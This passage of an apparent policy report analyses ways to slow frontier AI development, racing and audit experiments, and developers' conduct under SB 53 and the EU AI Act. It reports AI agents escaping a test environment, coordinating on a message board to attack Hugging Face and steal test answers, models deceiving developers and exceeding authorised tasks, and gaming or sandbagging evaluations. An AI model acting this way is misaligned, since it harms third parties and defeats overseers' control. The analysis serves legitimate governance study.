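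Auditors with extensive access inside the company would check the totals. The company would also have to publish all code and outputs from its safety compute, with limited exceptions, so its rivals would see any capability research it did there. Auditors would therefore not have to decide whether each project was about safety.

However, requiring publication does not ensure that the research is good. A company could use up its quota on large experiments that teach little, and keep its best staff on capabilities. The publication rule could also stop valuable work. Researchers who test whether a model could help build a biological weapon should not publish everything they find, so such tests would need an exception, but companies could use any exception to hide other work.

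The customer minimum is easier to measure, but a company without enough demand would have to cut its prices or leave chips idle. Cheaper access to existing models may be a benefit, and IFP argues that moving compute from risky research into wider use of AI could spread the technology's benefits further. A minimum of 100 per cent would amount to a pause, which Lifland and colleagues regard as a stopgap.

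### Limiting training loss

A language model first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Training loss measures how badly it predicts. Researchers usually calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token, then averaging the results over text the model has not seen. A model that always gave the correct token a 40 per cent chance would have a loss of 0.92. At 50 per cent, the loss would be 0.69. Perplexity, another common measure, is e raised to the power of the loss.

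In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published loss figures for the company's models since GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Two months earlier, he had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

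A limit on loss, unlike a limit on compute, covers gains from better algorithms, which lower loss even when a company buys no new chips. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A limit set 0.05 below the starting loss would take more than two years to reach at the old rate and less than four months at the new one. The faster rate is estimated from few models and a small sample of test text, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the loss curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

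Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most serious is that loss does not register reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out the figures for four OpenAI models:

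| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If governments had frozen pretraining loss at GPT-4's level in 2023, OpenAI could still have made most of its progress up to late 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The o3 model is far more capable than GPT-4o, although the two have almost the same loss. It is also more capable than GPT-4.5, despite having a worse loss.

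The other two drawbacks Kaplan raises concern how companies would respond. A company can shift its loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. A limit would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be the more dangerous way to make a model capable. It would prevent a developer from starting with a better pretrained model in order to rely less on reinforcement learning.

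Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of how a company could game a limit on pre-training loss. It could train a very capable model that gives zero probability to every word containing the letter Z, which would make the model's measured loss infinite. Auditors would catch this trick easily but might miss subtler ones. They would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Companies also measure loss on different text, so their figures are not comparable, though Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test.

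Nobody has produced a convincing figure for how much delay a loss limit would bring, and the delay could be small. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training could turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers without better pretraining. Companies would also keep discovering better pretraining methods that they were not yet allowed to use. These methods would create another overhang, and rivals could steal them. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would set a first shared standard that developers could extend to later stages of training.

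### Limiting measured capability

A limit on capability would cover progress from every source. Lifland and colleagues suggest a combined index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic's AECI is modelled, with some private benchmarks that companies cannot train for. The government or an outside evaluator would test both released and unreleased models and use the results mainly to tighten or loosen the compute minimums, which is more forgiving than using them to set a hard limit. Anthropic also favours combining several measures and, according to oaoage, wants to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

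A developer could appear to stay under a capability limit by training a model to do badly on the tests, or by postponing the last stage of training until after the evaluation. It could also make the same model more capable by improving the software around it. Honest measurement is difficult too. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 came from a single set of data, so a company accused of advancing too fast could probably find a credible analysis showing that it was not. A law would have to specify the measurement method before anyone knew which companies it would favour.

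The potential delay is large, since limiting progress to half the present rate would double the time to reach any given level of capability. But a company learns how capable a model is only after training it, when the model already exists. A combined index also counts all progress equally, so it could hold back a model better at medicine along with one better at building its own successor. IFP would avoid this by identifying the kinds of automated AI research that could cause severe harm and limiting only those, once they pass a threshold.

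Lifland and colleagues would ideally limit risk directly, for instance by forbidding any company from creating more than a 1 per cent existential risk per month. A company could then advance quickly whenever it had strong evidence of safety. A constant risk of 1 per cent per month would still add up to 11 per cent over a year, and officials would have to enforce the rule using assessors' judgements about an event that has never happened.

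### Making new models wait before they do AI research

Another proposal targets the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and colleagues would make companies wait some months, perhaps nine, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. Researchers would always work with older models, and a new model would have less opportunity to sabotage the training of its successor.

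Inspectors would need to know when each model finished training and what staff used it for. Both are open to dispute. A company might describe a major improvement as a small update to an old model, or let programmers use the new model on a product whose code was later used in research. Inspectors would also have to classify an enormous number of interactions between staff and AI.

METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the wait could slow progress today. If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, then without that extra help it would progress at about 1.2 times the earlier rate. Removing all of the extra help would slow the company by nearly two fifths. A nine-month wait would slow it less, because older models would still help. The effect would grow as AI took over more of the research, so the rule would be more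 useful against a future intelligence explosion than against present progress.

The wait could also hold back safety research. If the law counted automated safety work, of the kind Chen and colleagues tested, as AI research, safety teams would have to do it with models nine months out of date. An exemption would help them, but it would also give companies a reason to describe other research as safety work.

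### California's SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, is the most ambitious attempt to put these instruments into law. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December 2026. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the bill would require large frontier developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their compute between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. Independent verifiers would check the reports. The bill would also cap the compute used to build more capable systems.

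Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the caps target the five fastest-moving developers and that the state's emergency services office would adjust them every quarter. Mowshowitz writes that the bill would also delay the use of new models for AI research, and could lead to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or even on how far. Another bill in the same package would impose a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

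The combination has a clear advantage because each instrument covers some of the others' gaps. A company that found more efficient algorithms could get round a compute cap but not a limit on capability growth. Quarterly adjustment would let officials correct a badly chosen number without waiting for the legislature. But if METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed is right, the company would make nearly six months of progress, measured at the old rate, between adjustments.

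Mowshowitz endorses the bill because he believes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, could be less than a year away, and that a federal law is no longer a credible alternative. He says he would not have endorsed a similar bill a year ago because he would have worried that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. Several OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees have welcomed the bill. Mowshowitz responds to the complaint that such laws protect the leading companies from competition by saying that the restrictions fall on those companies.

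A cap on only the five fastest developers would let the sixth catch up without one, and would give a company near the boundary a reason to hide its progress. The commentator known as Roon, who is otherwise sympathetic to the bill, worries about using compute shares as a measure. Before the bill appeared, IFP warned more generally against rules that disadvantage cautious companies or create a regulatory apparatus likely to be misused. SB 27 would give one state office wide discretion over a few very valuable companies, and the office would need staff able to judge the companies' technical arguments every three months.

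Timing may limit the bill's effect more than any of these objections. The legislature starts work in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. SB 53 took effect in the January after it passed, and SB 27 would apply from January 2028 on the same timetable. If an intelligence explosion were due in mid-2028, as in the reference case above, a 15 per cent cap that began that January would delay it by about five months instead of twelve.

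## Controlled experiments on racing, audits and inspections

The theories above assume that a developer takes more risks when a rival does, and that better outside checks make a company more careful. Experiments can test simplified versions of both assumptions. Researchers have staged AI races between pairs of strangers and between language models. In the Indian state of Gujarat, economists changed how auditors and inspectors dealt with several hundred polluting factories.

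### A race between two strangers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people from the recruitment site Prolific, 340 of whom finished the task. Each played a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

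Only a player who won or tied the race risked a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in it. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 per cent maximum faced a 30 per cent risk.

The table shows what a player could expect to earn if both players made the same choice in every round, and how often participants chose Unsafe.

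| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

At a 10 per cent maximum, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60 per cent, a player earns more by matching the rival's choice, and two Safe players earn more than twice as much as two Unsafe ones. At 90 per cent, a player gives up less than two units, about three pence, by staying Safe against an Unsafe rival, but participants still chose Unsafe more often than not.

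Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but they found no difference. A player's general taste for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, did not predict Unsafe play either. The 10 per cent group chose Unsafe more often, but this is only weak evidence that risk matters. The researchers added that group later, and 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group. The difference in Unsafe play was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

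These results suggest that a larger private penalty may do little to slow a race, much as the size of fines made little difference in the American workplaces that Scholz studied. But people playing for £2 may not calculate their expected losses, whereas a company with billions at stake has staff to do so and could respond more strongly when those losses change.

### Copying the rival and catching up

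The clearest pattern was that players followed their rivals. In a regression on 2,888 decisions, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Given how often participants chose Unsafe overall, this corresponds to a rise in probability from roughly 46 to 67 per cent.

The size of this effect depends on the statistical method. After a player's own Safe move, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds that the player would move Unsafe next by 1.9 in the main analysis. In a second analysis, which gave each pair its own baseline, the figure was only 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. The second method may understate copying, because two players who copy each other end up with similar habits, which become part of the pair's baseline.

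Falling behind had a less consistent effect than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, enough to raise a 46 per cent chance to 53 per cent. This result was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for the player's first move. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates suggest the opposite pattern, with leaders slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. One explanation is that people who like to play Unsafe get ahead by doing so.

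Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating the associations as causal. Together, all the factors they measured, including rivals' moves, race position and age, explain only a small part of the variation in choices.

They also built a theoretical model in which players imitate strategies that earn more. When earnings strongly guide imitation, Unsafe play almost disappears at the 90 per cent maximum. The model matched what people did only when earnings had very little influence on imitation. The experiment therefore supports the assumption in formal racing models that players react to each other, but not the assumption that they calculate which choice earns the most.

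### If a rule binds only one player

No player in this experiment faced a legal limit, but the payoffs show what a one-sided limit could do. If a law required one player always to choose Safe, the other would need only one Unsafe move to finish half a step ahead. In a nine-round race under the 60 per cent maximum, that move would carry a setback risk of less than 7 per cent and raise the unrestricted player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 103. The restricted player's earnings would fall from 59 to about 9.

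Actual participants would probably take more risk than they needed to. If the rival's last move had the effect estimated above, a free player whose rival always chose Safe would choose Unsafe in about 46 per cent of rounds, compared with an average of 58 per cent in the experiment. This would reduce the free player's risk of a setback by only about a fifth, whereas a rule that bound both players would reduce it to zero.

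The bound player would also spend most of the race behind. A company in that position could not legally speed up, but it would have a strong reason to lobby against the law, move its research elsewhere or comply only in form.

In the game, a setback hurts only the player who caused it, and the loser is always safe. This leaves out the strongest reason for a law, which is the harm one developer can do to others. In a real AI race, a company that fell behind could still suffer from a catastrophe that the leader caused. That risk might make it more willing to support a common rule, or more desperate to catch up.

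### Language models as players

Language models are cheap experimental subjects, so researchers can use them to try out more complicated races. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven models play the same game, with up to five companies in a race. They first tested the models' understanding with questions about the rules, the current position and the payoffs. Models that could recite the rules well were sometimes poor at tracking the state of the race or working out expected earnings. Giving the models the correct arithmetic, or changing how they had to express their choices, could change what they did even under the same rules.

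Models that chose Unsafe equally often could also react differently to risk, to their rivals and to being behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, but the design makes any effect hard to isolate because more companies share the same earnings each round. When everyone plays Safe, each company earns a third of a unit per round in a race of three but loses a fifth of a unit in a race of five. Pham and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory. The findings are better evidence about the particular models and prompts than about how companies would behave.

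In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) added a regulator. One model played a developer, another a user deciding whether to trust the developer's AI, and a third a regulator deciding whether to enforce the rules. Safe development cost the developer 0.5 units, and an enforcing regulator fined an unsafe developer 1.5 units. If users bought the product regardless, the developer did better by complying whenever the chance of enforcement was above one third.

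Enforcement cost the regulator either 0.5 or 5 units, and imposing a fine cost another 0.5. If users trusted the AI regardless, the regulator gained from enforcing only when it caught an unsafe developer and received a reward larger than these costs. It gained nothing by checking a developer that complied, so it had less reason to keep checking when developers behaved well.

In single-round games, regulators played by GPT-4o enforced more often as the reward for catching offenders rose, but developers still complied only sometimes, and users mostly withheld their trust. The researchers then let users see the regulator's reputation and trust the AI only if the regulator was strict. This promoted trust, enforcement and safe development with GPT-4o, but led to little trust with Mistral Large. Both models are now old, and a result that reverses when the model changes is a poor guide to policy.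 The game also has only one developer, so it cannot show whether a fine would stop two rivals from copying each other's unsafe moves.

### Auditors whom the factory does not choose

Much stronger evidence on audits comes from an experiment in Gujarat that measured actual pollution. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The written rules looked strict. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

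Most of the reports were still unreliable. Plants paid about $480 for an audit that would have cost roughly $800 to do properly, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for one air pollutant, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings for this pollutant were just below the limit, low enough to pass without raising suspicion.

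Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this system for two years. Their sample was 473 plants, of which they randomly placed about half under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900, whatever the report said.
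- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut that share by 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came from the incentives and not simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

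About six months after the last audits, the plants' average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants under the old rules. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants influence the estimate, and limiting the weight of the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves it. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine because the same plants had polluted heavily before.

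The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made the cuts. They faced the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator found plants at more than ten times the limit, over 70 per cent of its actions against them were threats of closure or orders to cut off their electricity, compared with under 10 per cent for plants just over the limit.

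The trial tested all four changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize the bonus separately. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced a benefit of $7,300.

### Why more inspections achieved less

The same economists also tested a more obvious remedy, sending government inspectors more often. The two trials ran at the same time, but the inspection results appeared five years later. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) reported that doubling the inspection rate had only slightly improved compliance.

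They attribute the weak effect to the trial choosing plants for the extra inspections at random. The regulator normally concentrated on suspected offenders. It inspected half of all plants less than once a year, but could visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than its usual ones. In simulations based on the trial, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

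The audit reform avoided this problem because it improved the reports on both dirty and clean plants. Both results make sense if plants clean up only when the regulator is likely to get credible evidence of a violation serious enough to punish harshly. An extra visit to a plant slightly over the limit would usually lead to little more than a letter or a citation.

Random inspections can be more effective than this. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* found that they led to 9 per cent fewer serious injuries in American workplaces over the next five years, and that better targeting could prevent many more injuries.

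### What would carry over to AI developers

An auditor who depends on a company for work tends to report what the company wants, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI. Certificates, rotation and the threat of losing a licence did not prevent it in Gujarat. A law that requires independent AI audits therefore has to settle who chooses the auditor and who pays, as well as what qualifications the auditor needs.

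Assigning evaluators at random would be harder with a handful of AI developers and few qualified evaluators. An evaluator may need months to learn how a company trains and tests its models, so a new random draw every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where it is expensive for an auditor to get to know a client. A regulator could assign an embedded evaluator for several years and pay the evaluator from a levy on all developers.

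Targeting inspections should be easier for an AI regulator. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants and had to guess which ones to visit. An AI regulator could watch every frontier developer continuously, but would have to choose which models, tests and internal projects to examine. The 2018 trial suggests that officials should have some freedom to follow their suspicions when they make that choice.

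The greatest difference between pollution audits and AI audits is in what auditors can measure. A second engineer can sample the same chimney ten days later to check whether the first reading was honest. A second evaluator can also rerun a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, if the developer has kept the same version. Such rechecks could expose invented or selectively reported results, but they could not show whether the test captures the real danger. Paying evaluators a bonus when their results match the recheck could even discourage them from trying an unusual test that finds something others miss.

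Honest reports also reduced pollution only because the regulator was willing to close plants. California's regulator cannot order a company to withdraw a model, so better audits there might make reports more truthful without much changing what companies release. The European Commission can restrict or recall a model, which is closer to the threat of closure that made the dirtiest factories respond.

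Neither the races nor the factory trials lasted long enough to show how companies adapt to a rule over many years. The race experiment lasted about twenty minutes, and its players were anonymous and met only once. AI developers compete with the same rivals repeatedly, so they have more opportunity to build trust and more time to find loopholes. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who rechecked the readings in Gujarat might eventually have colluded with the auditors. That danger could be greater in AI, where the same few evaluators would probably have to do both the audits and the rechecks.

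## How developers have behaved under the first laws

Frontier developers have worked under SB 53 for eleven months and under the EU's duties for sixteen. In that time they have published new safety documents, given outside evaluators access and, in one case, withheld a finished model. It is less clear how much of this the laws caused. The public record is much fuller for OpenAI, whose models were behind the best-known incident of 2026, than for its rivals.

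### New frameworks and the releases that followed

Developers first had to decide whether to sign Europe's voluntary Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to the European Commission's list of signatories. Meta therefore has to show by other means that it meets its duties under the AI Act.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, the policy document that SB 53 requires. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the company committed to assessing each new model for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, it would place the model in one of three risk tiers, each with its own safeguards.

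The laws clearly shaped OpenAI's new framework. The EU Code tells signatories to assess the same four dangers that the framework covers and to use tiers. One of those dangers, harmful manipulation, is not part of California's definition of a catastrophic risk. But OpenAI seems to have written the new framework for regulators and to make its decisions using its older Preparedness Framework, which it first published in 2023, before either law existed. The company told Fortune that the older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the new one explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

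OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The safety reports for these models gave no tier for any of the four dangers. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026. OpenAI says it is confident that it complied.

For cyberattacks, the missing tier may be only a formal failure. OpenAI assessed Astra's hacking ability under the Preparedness Framework and gave it the highest rating, "critical". In August, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, which is a real precaution whatever the rating is called. The omission is more serious for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that danger, so the public got neither a tier nor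 an equivalent rating.

In an earlier dispute, OpenAI interpreted a rule it had written and judged that its own model complied. In February, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without the safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for the model's level of cyber risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the model's safety report.

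Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, so fear of the fine probably explains little of its conduct. SB 53 did allow the Midas Project, a small nonprofit, to accuse the company of breaking the law, which is a graver charge than breaking a promise. But the nonprofit's founder, Tyler Johnston, observes that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, although SB 53 doesn't require any outside review. Anthropic's policy and its reputation for caution are more likely explanations for the review than the law is.

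It is less clear whether frameworks have improved across the industry. Stelling and colleagues graded frameworks in 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and found many commitments too vague to check. Grading the 2026 frameworks by the same criteria would show whether they had become more precise, but not which law was responsible, because the European duties began only five months before the Californian ones. California could still ask for more precision, as Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in a framework among the choices the state has to make as it implements SB 53.

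### A cyberattack that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, which aimed to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents carried out more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED.

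The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR's summary of the law helps to explain why. Three of the four kinds of incident that a company must report within 15 days involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe, and nobody is known to have been hurt.

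The fourth kind is a model that deceives its developer to get round the controls on it. This is closer to what happened, but SB 53 counts such deception only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered a duty to report. If experts are unsure whether a reporting rule covers hundreds of agents attacking another company, the rule is unlikely to produce much evidence about loss of control.

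The legislature created this gap. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that late amendments limited some categories of incident to cases of actual harm. Technology companies lobbied to weaken the bill, but that doesn't prove they asked for this particular change.

The public learned of the hack anyway, largely because its victim, Hugging Face, announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its role days later. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar breakouts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The companies' concern for their reputations probably best explains these disclosures. Once one company had admitted a breakout, the others would have looked worse if someone had discovered theirs later. But this concern gives a company much less reason to disclose a breakout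 that no outsider has noticed.

OpenAI disclosed more when it was subpoenaed. The California Attorney General's Office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it had served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September. By mid-November, the state said the company had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accused OpenAI of answering its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and of refusing to detail all the incidents it knew about.

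### Enforcement through older laws

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants money and a court order to stop OpenAI's risky activities.

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that OpenAI misled the public. The company had promised to test experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off during testing and ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the hack that agents had escaped. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

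If the court accepts the state's argument, a company's published safety promises could become evidence against it. That would give developers a reason both to keep their promises and to promise less.

The older laws probably offered Bonta a stronger remedy. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, but a judge can order the company to stop. Developers in California therefore face a larger and less predictable legal threat than SB 53 alone suggests, and a court case may last far longer than the models it concerns.

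Enforcement of SB 53 depends on staff. Rishi Bommasani, a lead author of the state report that influenced the law, told CalMatters (2025) that the law's effectiveness would depend heavily on the agencies enforcing it and the resources they receive. Agencies and developers recruit from the same pool of experts. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined the emergency office, another Anthropic and a third OpenAI.

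The European Commission has had the power to fine developers for only four months. That is too short to investigate a complicated breach, so its threat of enforcement is still largely untested.

### Protection for employees who raise concerns

Employees could fill some of the gaps in reporting, because they often learn of a danger before anyone outside the company does. On 29 September, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Whistleblower protection is meant to help employees take such warnings to someone who will act on them.

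SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff who work on critical risks. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour would have a good claim to protection, but a product manager who happens to see agents leaving a test environment might not.

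California's general whistleblower law already protects any employee who reports a breach of the law. The narrowing therefore matters most for dangers that are legal, as many still are under SB 53. If the Hugging Face attack was not a reportable incident, a product manager who told the state about it could not claim the general law's protection on the ground that the company had failed to report it.

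The penalty is also small. LawAI puts it at $10,000 for each violation of the whistleblower rules, a hundredth of the maximum for other breaches of SB 53. A company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. Fear of a lawsuit or bad publicity may still keep managers from retaliating, but outsiders would have no easy way to see this.

### Whether the duties delayed any release

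The best evidence on delay comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11 per cent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the figure for the UK was 7 per cent. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation.

Data protection law caused most of these delays, especially its limits on training with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything, although the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for the last ten months of the period. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model was late in Europe. The best estimate is therefore that the AI Act caused about zero delay up to May 2026.

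This estimate covers only releases from before the Commission could impose fines. Because it compares Europe with the United States, it also would not show a delay if a legal duty made a company postpone a release everywhere at once. SB 53 could have caused such a delay.

OpenAI's conduct suggests that SB 53 caused little delay. The company released three models in four months without publishing the tiers that its new framework called for. The law might have slowed the company down if it had waited to finish those assessments.

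Even a real delay of a week or two would have done little for safety. In Gan's calibration, delaying development at every company by one week lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 74.5 per cent. Delaying only a model's release would lower it less, because a company can train its next model while it waits to sell the current one.

The European data protection cases show that law can delay a release. Users in the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-performing model, though programmers had access from the start. GovAI attributes the difference between the EU and the UK to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the rules applied. The AI Act could have a similar effect now that fines are possible. But these delays mostly change where people can use a model, and don't give safety researchers more time before it exists.

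Direct government orders can act faster. GovAI notes that US export controls led Anthropic to pull its widely available Fable model and a restricted version of Mythos. It suggests that national security concerns in Washington may now limit European access more than regulation does.

### Precautions that no law required

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord mentions possible future laws but creates none.

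The companies had several reasons to sign the accord. It followed a run of alarming safety failures, the president had asked them to sign, and a voluntary pact might make a binding law seem unnecessary. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, but Amodei called it only "a start".

Anthropic has gone furthest on outside evaluation, one of the accord's promises. In October it announced that six METR staff had access like that of employees (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each evaluator works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay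 publication.

The accord did not prompt Anthropic's arrangement. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic before publishing their assessment of the company's research speed, so they must have started before the signing. Internal policy and reputation are more plausible causes. OpenAI's case is harder to judge, because it announced its agreements in the same month that California sued it and state officials recommended compulsory outside oversight. Fear of law and damage to its reputation may both have mattered.

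Embedded evaluators have already told the public things that a company would have little reason to announce, such as METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving. But Anthropic redacted parts of that assessment, which shows the limits of a voluntary arrangement. The developers also chose their evaluators, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old rules. METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic is encouraging, but a less independent evaluator could accept the same terms and criticise much less.

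OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of a precaution with a commercial cost. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026 that the company had dropped the planned October release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

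No American law set the standard that the model failed. The EU Code's rule on acceptable risk and SB 53's duty to follow a published framework could still have given OpenAI's safety staff more influence. But the immediate reason OpenAI held the model back was an internal rule. The company was already rewriting its safety rules after its agents' escapes, and the state was investigating it. OpenAI also had a business reason to hold the model back, because customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

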